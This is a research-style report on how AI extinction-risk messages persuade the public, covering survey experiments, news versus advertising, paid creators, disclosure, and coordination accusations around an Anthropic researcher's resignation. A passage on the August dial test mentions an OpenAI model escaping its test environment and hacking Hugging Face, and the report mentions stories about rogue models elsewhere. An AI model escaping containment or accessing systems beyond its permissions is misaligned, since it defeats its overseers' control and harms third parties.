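A better documented before-and-after study comes from a book event. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes before audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

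Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Their mean rose by 12 points, and none of them lowered their estimate. The mean rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups started from similar estimates, so those who had heard only a little weren't simply catching up with everyone else.

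This audience was very different from the general public. They had come out on a weekday evening for a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares was also testing his own talk, with no control group. Forty people who answered the first survey are missing from the matched sample, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the true shift was smaller. Still, a wish to please the speaker would not obviously affect newcomers so much more than experts. The difference between them suggests that a first encounter with the argument changes people's views more than a fifth. If so, each new round of publicity would have less effect on people who followed the last one.

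### Randomised headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on AI risk messages. It reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans and some Britons. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across topics.

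The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the full range. The Observatory's articles raised concern by 7 to 15% of its scale. Whole articles should have a larger effect than headlines, and the questions were different, but part of the gap is probably because only Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect against a control group.

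Even this result depends somewhat on the scale. When participants in the third experiment answered a similar question from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31, which looked statistically significant until Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of things they were testing. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, an ordinary test would still be expected to "confirm" three or four:

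$$69 \times 0.05 \approx 3.5$$

The correction raised the probability of seeing a rise that large by chance from 4% to 25%. The two results on the five-point scale remained statistically significant.

Critics of the 2023 open letters had complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, and the experiments were designed to test this. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, a result of borderline significance after correction, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

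Reading these headlines is fairly close to how most people encounter a news story, since many never click through to the article. But the headlines didn't name a sponsor, so the experiments can't show whether the same words would have been less effective in an advertisement. Participants also gave their ratings in the same survey in which they saw the headlines, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasted.

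### When more information did nothing

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI, showed them descriptions of 16 possible problems, and then asked again. According to Travis M. in *What's scaring people about AI?*, the descriptions did not increase their general concern.

Participants ranked superintelligence 13th of the 16 risks, even though its description ended with the possible extinction of all life on earth. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. The average rating for superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned", so people took it seriously but were more concerned about problems they could already see.

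Two explanations could reconcile this result with the Observatory's. First, Clearer Thinking asked about AI in general, and 55% of participants were already highly concerned about its effects on society, so one more description of a danger had less room to raise their concern. Second, it asked about each of the 16 problems only once, after participants had read the description, so it would have missed a jump in concern about superintelligence in particular. This study also had no control group, but that matters less when concern stays flat than when it rises, unless something else in the survey was reducing concern.

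AI experts were also hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), their concern rose only slightly after they read short texts on AI safety, and the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. They liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best. Together with the Harvard results, this makes it doubtful that better explanations alone will persuade people who already know the field.

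### Comparing one message with another

Campaigners often test messages against each other instead of against no message. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 short messages on six themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions by picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.

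The method forces people to choose, so some theme has to come last even if all six work well. It also relies on people's opinions about what would persuade them. An extinction message could lose every comparison and still leave people more worried about extinction than a winning message about jobs, which may not make them think of extinction at all. The result is useful for getting signatures on a petition about AI, but much less useful for informing the public about one specific danger.

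The opinion research firm Engagious tested how people respond to arguments as they hear them. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while a speaker reads a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests with conservative and liberal men and women. The script used in late July 2026 argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

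For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's model escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face. Participants who might have dismissed the danger as science fiction now found it plausible, and many were horrified. Most had never heard of the incident, although OpenAI had disclosed it about two weeks or more earlier and people who follow AI considered it enormous. An advertiser could still have told it to them as news.

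The comparison isn't randomised. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and left out a weak argument about AI making people dumber, and the participants may have differed. But the finding fits the view that the summer's hacks helped Coxon's warning spread. It also casts some doubt on the idea that a warning is credible because it comes from a famous insider. Participants in both rounds supported specific safety rules, and in July that support did not depend on whether they feared a catastrophe.

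### Publicity and advertising for consumer products

Marketing researchers have directly compared news coverage with advertising, though for products such as soap and holidays rather than for the risk of extinction. Individual studies conflict, so Eisend and Küster (2010) combined their results statistically in a meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of publicity versus advertising*. They define publicity as editorial space that someone obtains for promotion without appearing as the sponsor, which is close to earned media.

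Each route has an advantage. Readers are sceptical of an advertisement because they know who paid for it, so publicity gains from the credibility of the outlet. The advertiser, on the other hand, controls the message and can put the information in its best light, so readers tend to judge the content of an advertisement more favourably. If $C$ is what publicity gains through credibility and $E$ is what it loses through the evaluation of its content, then

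$$\text{net advantage of publicity} = C - E$$

Eisend and Küster found that the credibility gain $C$ was on average about three times $E$, which puts publicity well ahead. But publicity led only for products that people knew nothing about, and advertising did better for familiar ones. This is probably because people who know a product can judge the claims themselves and rely less on the source. If prior knowledge reduces only $C$, publicity loses its lead once $C$ has fallen by two thirds.

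If the same pattern holds for AI risk, press coverage had its greatest advantage over advertising in early 2023, when few people had considered the subject, and that advantage should have shrunk since. A campaigner in 2027 would then have less reason to spend extra to get coverage from independent journalists and more reason to buy advertisements, whose wording the campaigner can control.

However, the public may not yet know AI risk in the way that someone who has drunk a brand of coffee knows that brand. Most Americans have used a chatbot, which may make them confident judges of chatbots but doesn't help them judge whether a much more capable system would escape human control. They have heard of that danger but can't test it. If so, AI risk may stay an unfamiliar product for a long time, and the credibility of the source will still matter. Some participants had missed the Hugging Face story,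 which suggests that people may have absorbed little about AI risk despite the high levels of concern in the September 2026 polls.

Studies of consumer products are a poor guide for other reasons too. Viewers may distrust ads from a nonprofit such as the Future of Life Institute less than ads for shampoo because the nonprofit has nothing to sell, or they may distrust them more if they suspect a political motive. Experimenters also usually compare a favourable article with a favourable advertisement, but campaigners can't count on favourable articles, so the experiments may overstate the value of seeking press coverage. Eisend and Küster, however, think academic studies underestimate the effect of publicity because of how experimenters design them.

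Eisend and Küster list a 1985 paper by Salmon and colleagues among the conflicting studies, in which advertising did better than news coverage. That paper is closer to the subject of this report because it tested advocacy advertising, which promotes a position instead of a product. A single study is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the average result for products also applies to causes.

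Eisend and Küster also found that advertorials (advertisements made to look like editorial material) were especially effective because they combined a journalist's credibility with the sponsor's control. ControlAI's sponsored SciShow episode is somewhat similar, since viewers hear the message from a presenter they already trust. But advertorials work partly because readers don't notice who paid, and relying on that would be a big risk for a campaign that asks people to distrust AI companies.

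### Random dates for news stories

True experiments on news coverage are very hard to run because editors don't let researchers decide what to print. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White spent almost five years persuading them. They signed up 48 mostly small American media outlets, and 33 of these took part in the main experiment, which was run 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

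Each time, the researchers chose a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs, and brought together two to five outlets that wanted to cover it. The outlets agreed on a more specific subject and prepared their articles as they normally would. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similarly quiet and chose one at random. The outlets published the articles that week, usually on a Tuesday, and carried on as usual in the other. Because the week was chosen at random, the researchers could attribute any average difference between the two weeks in what people wrote on Twitter to the articles.

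On the first day, posts about the policy area rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. The effect then declined and was roughly zero by the sixth day. Over the week, three additional articles produced about 13,000 additional posts. King and colleagues describe this as an increase of 62.7%, but they measure it against a single day's posts. It is an increase of 10.4% against the whole week's posts. The number of different people posting rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from a few enthusiasts posting more. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally.

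The articles also shifted the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points towards the views they expressed. They may have changed people's minds, or they may only have prompted people who already agreed to speak up.

For AI risk, this is good evidence that even modest coverage in small outlets can get people talking. The experiment may understate what a large newspaper can do. When The New York Times reported on fracking and drinking water in a quiet week, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day, though that is a single observation without randomisation. But the researchers avoided breaking news and busy weeks, so the experiment can't show whether an article on extinction would lose attention or gain it by appearing in the same week as a new model or a large hack.

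The outlets also promoted their articles as usual, including with ads on Google and social media. The treatment therefore included a little paid media, and the journalism alone may have had a somewhat smaller effect.

### Television ads and how fast they fade

Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas gave researchers similar control over advertising. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues used about $2 million of the campaign's television and radio advertising in early 2006. They randomised the starting date and the amount of television time in 18 media markets, and pollsters called voters every day to ask whom they preferred.

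J-PAL, a research centre at MIT, summarises the experiment in *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, which reports an average gain of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the television ads ran. The effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, or essentially zero. Radio ads had no significant effect.

At the highest volume, the television ads cost about $3 million a week. J-PAL calculates that a five-point shift among 14 million voters is 700,000 people, at less than $5 each. That is cheap for a campaign in the last week before an election. But if the effect disappears as soon as the ads stop, sustaining the shift for ten weeks costs $30 million, or about $43 per person.

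The Future of Life Institute would face the same problem with its ads. Perry's heaviest advertising cost about 21 cents per voter per week. The five states in the institute's campaign have around 23 million adults, so even at 2006 prices, the same intensity would cost about $4.9 million a week, and the $8 million budget would last less than twelve days. The institute could spend less per adult each week to make the money last longer, but then it should expect a smaller effect while the ads are running.

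Ads for a candidate may be a misleading comparison, because voters hear about a governor from many other sources. In *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves*, Kalla and Broockman (2021) tested interest group ads about issues, the kind of ad closest to an AI risk campaign. They randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of television ads about either immigration or protecting transgender people from discrimination, and surveyed the voters while the ads were on, one day after the ads stopped, or three days after.

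Voters remembered seeing the ads, but three of the four had very little influence on opinion, and the effect of the fourth was gone within a day. This is a bad sign for ad campaigns about AI risk, because it shows that people can see and remember a campaign without being persuaded by it. More encouragingly, voters also remembered a fact from one of the ads, so a viewer might remember that some leading scientists fear extinction even after their own fear has worn off.

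The six days that discussion on Twitter took to return to normal can't be compared with the one day that the fourth ad's effect took, because people usually stop posting about a subject long before they stop believing what they read about it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions, and estimates that the effect of one short article or video clip can last for up to a week. The articles and clips came from partisan media and participants saw them as part of a study, but the result suggests that news can outlast an ad by a few days, though not that one burst of coverage will still be affecting opinion months later.

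Repeated exposure might build a more lasting effect, and both advertising and long-running news coverage depend on this. Baum and colleagues calculate that detecting such a build-up would take an unrealistic number of respondents. Campaigners who say that a sustained effort works where a single burst doesn't may be right, but researchers can hardly test their claim.

### The missing experiment

No study has randomly assigned people to receive the same AI risk message as an advertisement or as a news story and recorded what each version cost. A researcher could do part of this fairly easily by filming one report on the Hugging Face incident and showing it to some people as a news item, to others as an ad from a named nonprofit, and something unrelated to a control group. She would ask everyone about extinction the next day and again a month later. She would need about 4,400 people per group,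 or some 13,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference between two versions. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost that many across their three experiments.

An experiment comparing news and ad versions of a message would measure how persuasive each is per viewer, which may matter less than how many people see it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Even if the news version were twice as convincing as the ad, a campaigner would still care more about whether it reached a hundred thousand people or a hundred million.

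Measuring the reach and cost of ads and press coverage would require a field experiment that buys ads in randomly chosen places and seeks coverage in others. King and colleagues' method can't be used to measure what coverage costs, because their outlets had agreed to publish before the experiment began, and most attempts to get press coverage fail because editors don't agree to it.

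## Campaigns that mix advertising with press coverage

Outside experiments, campaigners usually mix advertising with press coverage. They buy ads that reporters then write about, or pay YouTubers for access to an audience that came for something else. This makes it harder to work out what each costs, and the audience may not know who paid.

### Ads that became news

In July 2026 Anthropic bought time during the World Cup for a 90-second film called *There's Hope in Hard Questions*. *Inviting hard questions* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced the campaign, gives examples of hard questions, such as who decides the rules for AI and whether it makes the world more dangerous. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the film opens on a burning house. Later a voice asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds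 of headstones.

STALKR, which helped find the pictures for Anthropic's campaign, wrote in *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) that they included "outright provocative imagery", chosen to make viewers ask questions. Many viewers responded by questioning Anthropic. One viral post joked that when the company raises the subject of stopping superintelligence, "we show 300 American gravestones for half a second". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "i thought this was satire". The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that several viewers found the tone disturbing.

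The coverage was blunter about the danger than the ad. Landymore's headline mentions extinction outright, while none of the voiceovers that reporters quoted mentions it. But Landymore also told readers that Anthropic was trying to convince them it was the good guy of the industry.

Fast Company Middle East argued that people were reacting to Anthropic rather than the film, because anything the company makes can come across as pandering or trivial. Anthropic had gathered the views of more than 120,000 people for the campaign, but this evidently didn't solve the problem. Landymore thought a viewer could have mistaken the opening for a public service announcement. People might have responded more warmly to the same pictures if a medical charity had paid for them, though nobody has tested that.

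Five months earlier, Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial had shown a chatbot interrupting a therapy session with an advertisement. Altman responded to that commercial too. Fortune (2026) quoted a marketing columnist who called the campaign the first effective brand strategy in AI. Both ads got extra publicity because a famous rival answered them. A nonprofit would struggle to copy this, since few people as well known as Altman have a reason to reply to its ads.

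The free publicity may also be worth less than it seems. Suppose an ad costs $2 million and delivers 8 minutes of viewing per dollar, the rough figure for online advertising, for a total of 16 million minutes. If people then read articles about the ad a million times, for 57 seconds each, they add 0.95 million minutes, or about 6%. Doubling the total would take about 17 million readings.

### Paid creators

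Besides the SciShow episode, ControlAI sponsored another collaboration, which The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't name and which drew 1.6 million views. Together the two had more than 400 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel. ControlAI paid to reach audiences that the creators had built over years by making videos people chose to watch.

ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow is public. When reporters asked Hank Green about it, he pointed to his unsponsored interviews with people of differing views, including the one about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI's money also helped to produce that interview if the sponsorship got Green interested in the subject, but not if he was already interested, and he may not know which is true.

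Green also told a national newspaper that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". This is awkward for ControlAI, but it is also decent evidence that the fee didn't buy his opinion, since an actor in a commercial would be unlikely to say something like that about the product.

Other funders pay creators without buying a particular video. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks in Berkeley, on condition that 60% of the content they produced in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, such as extinction or automation. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work and jobs to a TikTok audience that is about 70% women. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded 30 projects through a media accelerator it started in 2025, with plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to the application form.

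These programmes are closer to grants than to ads, because the creators choose what to say. Viewers might still want to know about a 60% quota, and the newspaper didn't report whether the fellows had to mention it in their videos. American disclosure rules for influencers mainly cover products and services, so a video about AI risk may well fall outside them.

### What disclosure does to persuasion

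*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers on how people react when they learn that somebody paid for what they are watching. Disclosure lowered their opinion of the brand and the source, made the message less credible to them, and made them more resistant to persuasion.

A label can make people recognise that they are looking at advertising and think about why the sponsor paid for it. Eisend and colleagues found that recognising the advertising helped people remember the brand but didn't change their opinion of it, while understanding the motive changed their opinion but didn't affect their memory. The damage therefore seems to come from suspicion about motives, which may be less of a problem for a nonprofit that wants to prevent human extinction than for a company selling a product. But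 the gain in memory is worth less to ControlAI, because it needs viewers to remember the danger rather than the sponsor's name.

Nearly all of this research is about brands, so it can't say how much disclosure would cost a campaign on AI risk. Some invented numbers show why hiding the money is probably a mistake even if the cost is substantial. Say that a video is worth 100 to the campaign if nobody knows about the payment and 80 if the creator discloses it. If the creator hides it and a journalist finds out, the video is worth −100, because viewers feel deceived and distrust the campaign's other messages too. If $p$ is the chance of being found out, hiding the payment pays only when

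$$100(1-p) - 100p > 80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 10\%$$

The chance is surely higher than one in ten, because dozens of creators are on the payroll and hostile super PACs are looking for evidence of a paid movement.

### Press officers and paid reporters

When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired John Sherman, a Peabody Award-winning journalist, it put him in charge of both paid and earned media. CAIS's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* lists video ads, influencer deals and press placements among his team's planned work, and names him as the organisation's spokesman for interviews. Because his job covers both, any split of his salary between advertising and press coverage would be a guess.

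Sherman's own podcast had reached 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. He kept his message blunt for the announcement, saying that extinction would mean "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". A reporter can quote that line, though few television stations would accept it in a commercial.

Experts can also practise for interviews. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the Frame fellows that terms like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He had tried alternatives on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that "I think we might all die" got them asking questions. Audiences don't hear about this preparation, and they have little reason to object to it, since politicians and executives also prepare for interviews. Practice makes the expert clearer without affecting the editor's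 decision to run the story.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms, and some of its money comes from foundations that also fund AI safety research. The arrangement is defensible if editors choose the stories and readers can find out who pays. Even then, the funding can influence coverage, because a newsroom with a funded AI reporter will run more AI stories than one without.

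AI companies give money to newspapers too. The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in one sentence of its report on paid creators, a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. A reader who worries about foundation grants has at least as much reason to worry about a newspaper's contract with a company it covers.

### Who controls the message

An advertiser chooses the words, place and date, and takes no follow-up questions. Jacob Coxon had that kind of control over his seven posts about leaving Anthropic, but not over how others interpreted them.

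Forlini complained that Coxon left the public anxious and unsure what to do, and wrote that he had suggested no new legislation. But he had tentatively suggested a policy, a temporary ban on making models more capable, and readers of her column wouldn't have learned of it. Coxon is partly to blame, because he gave the idea half a sentence and addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers.

The next day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Coxon's appeal to researchers to consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions". But hardly any of the newspaper's readers work at an AI company, so even accurate coverage of it gave most of them nothing to do.

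In interviews, Coxon also discussed things he might have preferred to leave aside. He had said in the thread that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He then told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. This is compatible with his earlier statement but much milder. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, since he had revealed nothing secret about them.

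Within two days some of the coverage was about Coxon himself. Bolt (2026) wrote in the headline of *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that several factions were scapegoating Coxon over personal matters and details of his X account. An ad with an anonymous narrator avoids this problem because it gives the press no named person to write about.

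Still, Anthropic chose every frame of its World Cup film and couldn't stop people from turning the conversation to Anthropic. An advertiser loses control over an ad when somebody famous replies to it. Control lasts longer if nobody talks about the ad, but then the ad misses the extra attention that discussion brings.

A campaigner could use ads to add what press coverage leaves out. In the week of Coxon's resignation, $90,000 would have bought 10 million impressions at the average YouTube price of $9 per thousand, enough to put one specific request in front of many newly worried people. But the campaigner would need to prepare the ad beforehand, and critics would take its sudden appearance as proof that someone had planned the whole episode.

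### Hype, moral panic or coordination

Critics make three different accusations about extinction coverage, and the evidence for them isn't equally good.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that the warnings serve the companies. Tobacco executives in the 1950s avoided regulation by asking for more research into present harms, while AI executives, he says, avoid it by pointing to enormous future harms. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of the technology can control it. He notes that no executive who called for a pause in March 2023 did so. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the CAIS statement and, moments later, praised the companies'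 voluntary rules.

This shows that extinction talk was compatible with light regulation, but not that the talk caused it. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement between the companies is unlikely, and suggests that they just noticed how well the story worked. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign in their experiments that such warnings distract the public from present harms, although legislators might react differently. Kayser-Bril's account also covers only people who gain from AI, so it fits an Anthropic commercial fairly well but a hunger striker badly.

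By September 2026 the strategy, if it was one, had stopped working. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the AI companies as in "full panic" about public dislike of AI and unsure how to advertise its benefits amid stories about rogue models. It said the suspicion persists because a company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development will sound either hypocritical or like it is using fear as marketing. Coxon anticipated the charge by writing "This is not a marketing stunt", and he had given up his Anthropic shares, though not his OpenAI ones.

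Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the coverage a panic, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters pass on warnings without mentioning the movements behind them, effective altruism and the rationalist community, or their main funders, such as the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. She asks newsrooms to say who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. She also wants them to avoid presenting utopia and apocalypse as the only options, stop describing AI as if it were human, and give more space to cautious experts who have evidence.

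These are reasonable requests, and some reporters now meet the one about money. The Washington Post's report named both billionaires and noted that they had invested early in Anthropic. It also named donors on the other side, where super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump spend money attacking "doomers". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Readers need to know who funds each side, but the funding doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

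Freethink also gives a simpler reason why newspapers print so much about extinction. A Guardian journalist reported that the paper's article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as its article on the best ones. Figures like that give editors a reason to run such stories even if no billionaire encourages them to.

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, makes the strongest accusation, calling Coxon's resignation "an op". It argues that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted to frighten the government into regulations that would hurt its rivals. Its best evidence comes from Parker Thayer, a researcher who looked at who shared Coxon's post in the first 15 minutes. The first three people to quote the post held senior positions at Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project. Each group, or in one case its sister charity, had received between about $500,000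 and $2.5 million from Tallinn on the advice of the same grant-making fund.

Thayer asked what the odds of that were. They are better than they sound, because the people most likely to notice a resignation over AI safety work for AI safety groups, and Tallinn funds many of those. If 60% of the likely early sharers had his money, all three would have it

$$0.6^3 \approx 22\%$$

of the time by chance. Even if coordination made the pattern certain, the pattern would be less than five times as likely with coordination as without it. The 60% is a guess, but the point holds for any fairly high share.

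The speed at which Coxon's post spread is more suspicious than the funding. His account had been almost inactive, so people who shared the post within minutes had probably either just read The Wall Street Journal's exclusive or known what was coming. Lambert suspects, without claiming to have proof, that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and considers it normal practice. Coxon told Fox News that he hadn't coordinated with any third party. But he had certainly arranged the story with the Journal, so either he didn't count newspapers as third parties or his denial was wrong.

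None of this implicates Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, began by saying that he was posting in a personal capacity, although an employee following orders could write the same. The Daily Wire has no message, payment or witness connecting the company to the resignation, and it concedes that frightening the public shortly before a share sale looks like self-sabotage. It also found a photograph of Coxon on the website of Newspeak, a British organisation that it describes as specialising in influence campaigns. The photograph may show that he knew politically active people, but not that anyone ran a campaign through him.

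The Daily Wire is also wrong that nearly the whole Democratic Party joined in within hours. By the count it cites, two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives responded with calls for regulation, and three of them were Republicans. That leaves 17 of the roughly 260 members of Congress on the Democratic side. Neither Lambert's nor Lichtenberg's explanation requires a conspiracy. Lambert says most politicians were taking advantage of a popular issue, and Lichtenberg says an already uneasy public was ready to spread the warning.

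People on the other side of the AI debate face similar accusations. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China, and asked whether somebody was paying them. Similar wording is better evidence of coordination than a shared donor, because people who merely agree seldom use the same phrases, but it can't show that anyone was paid.

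### Spending money on coverage without ruining it

Donors could reliably get another resignation by paying for it, but the payment would probably destroy most of the resignation's value. Suppose an employee would lose $500,000 in shares by leaving and expects $100,000 in legal bills. If she resigns anyway, the public can infer that speaking out is worth at least $600,000 to her. They couldn't infer anything from her resignation if a donor covered the whole $600,000, since someone with no strong views might take the same deal.

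Legal aid also reduces her sacrifice, but only by $100,000, so her resignation is still nearly as strong evidence of her sincerity. If lawyers offer the aid to anyone with a lawful disclosure, regardless of its content, it also avoids paying people for an opinion, as a payment that depended on their warning of extinction would.

Paying people to speak up doesn't always destroy their credibility. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and investigators still use what they say because they can check it against documents. Coxon asked the public to believe that AI researchers are sincerely afraid, but he offered nothing they could check, so his claim depended on his own sincerity. A payment would have hurt his credibility much more than that of someone with internal emails. Because he had no such evidence, a whistleblower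 lawyer could have done little for him beyond advising him on what he was allowed to say.

Donors can also pay for research that reporters can verify. Drew Spartz's video with 10 million views was about an experiment that Anthropic had published, so viewers could look up the paper whether or not they trusted him. Ladish founded Palisade Research to produce such findings, but he now thinks there are plenty of them and too few people to explain them to the public. If he's right, additional money should go to training and paying communicators, where disclosure matters most.
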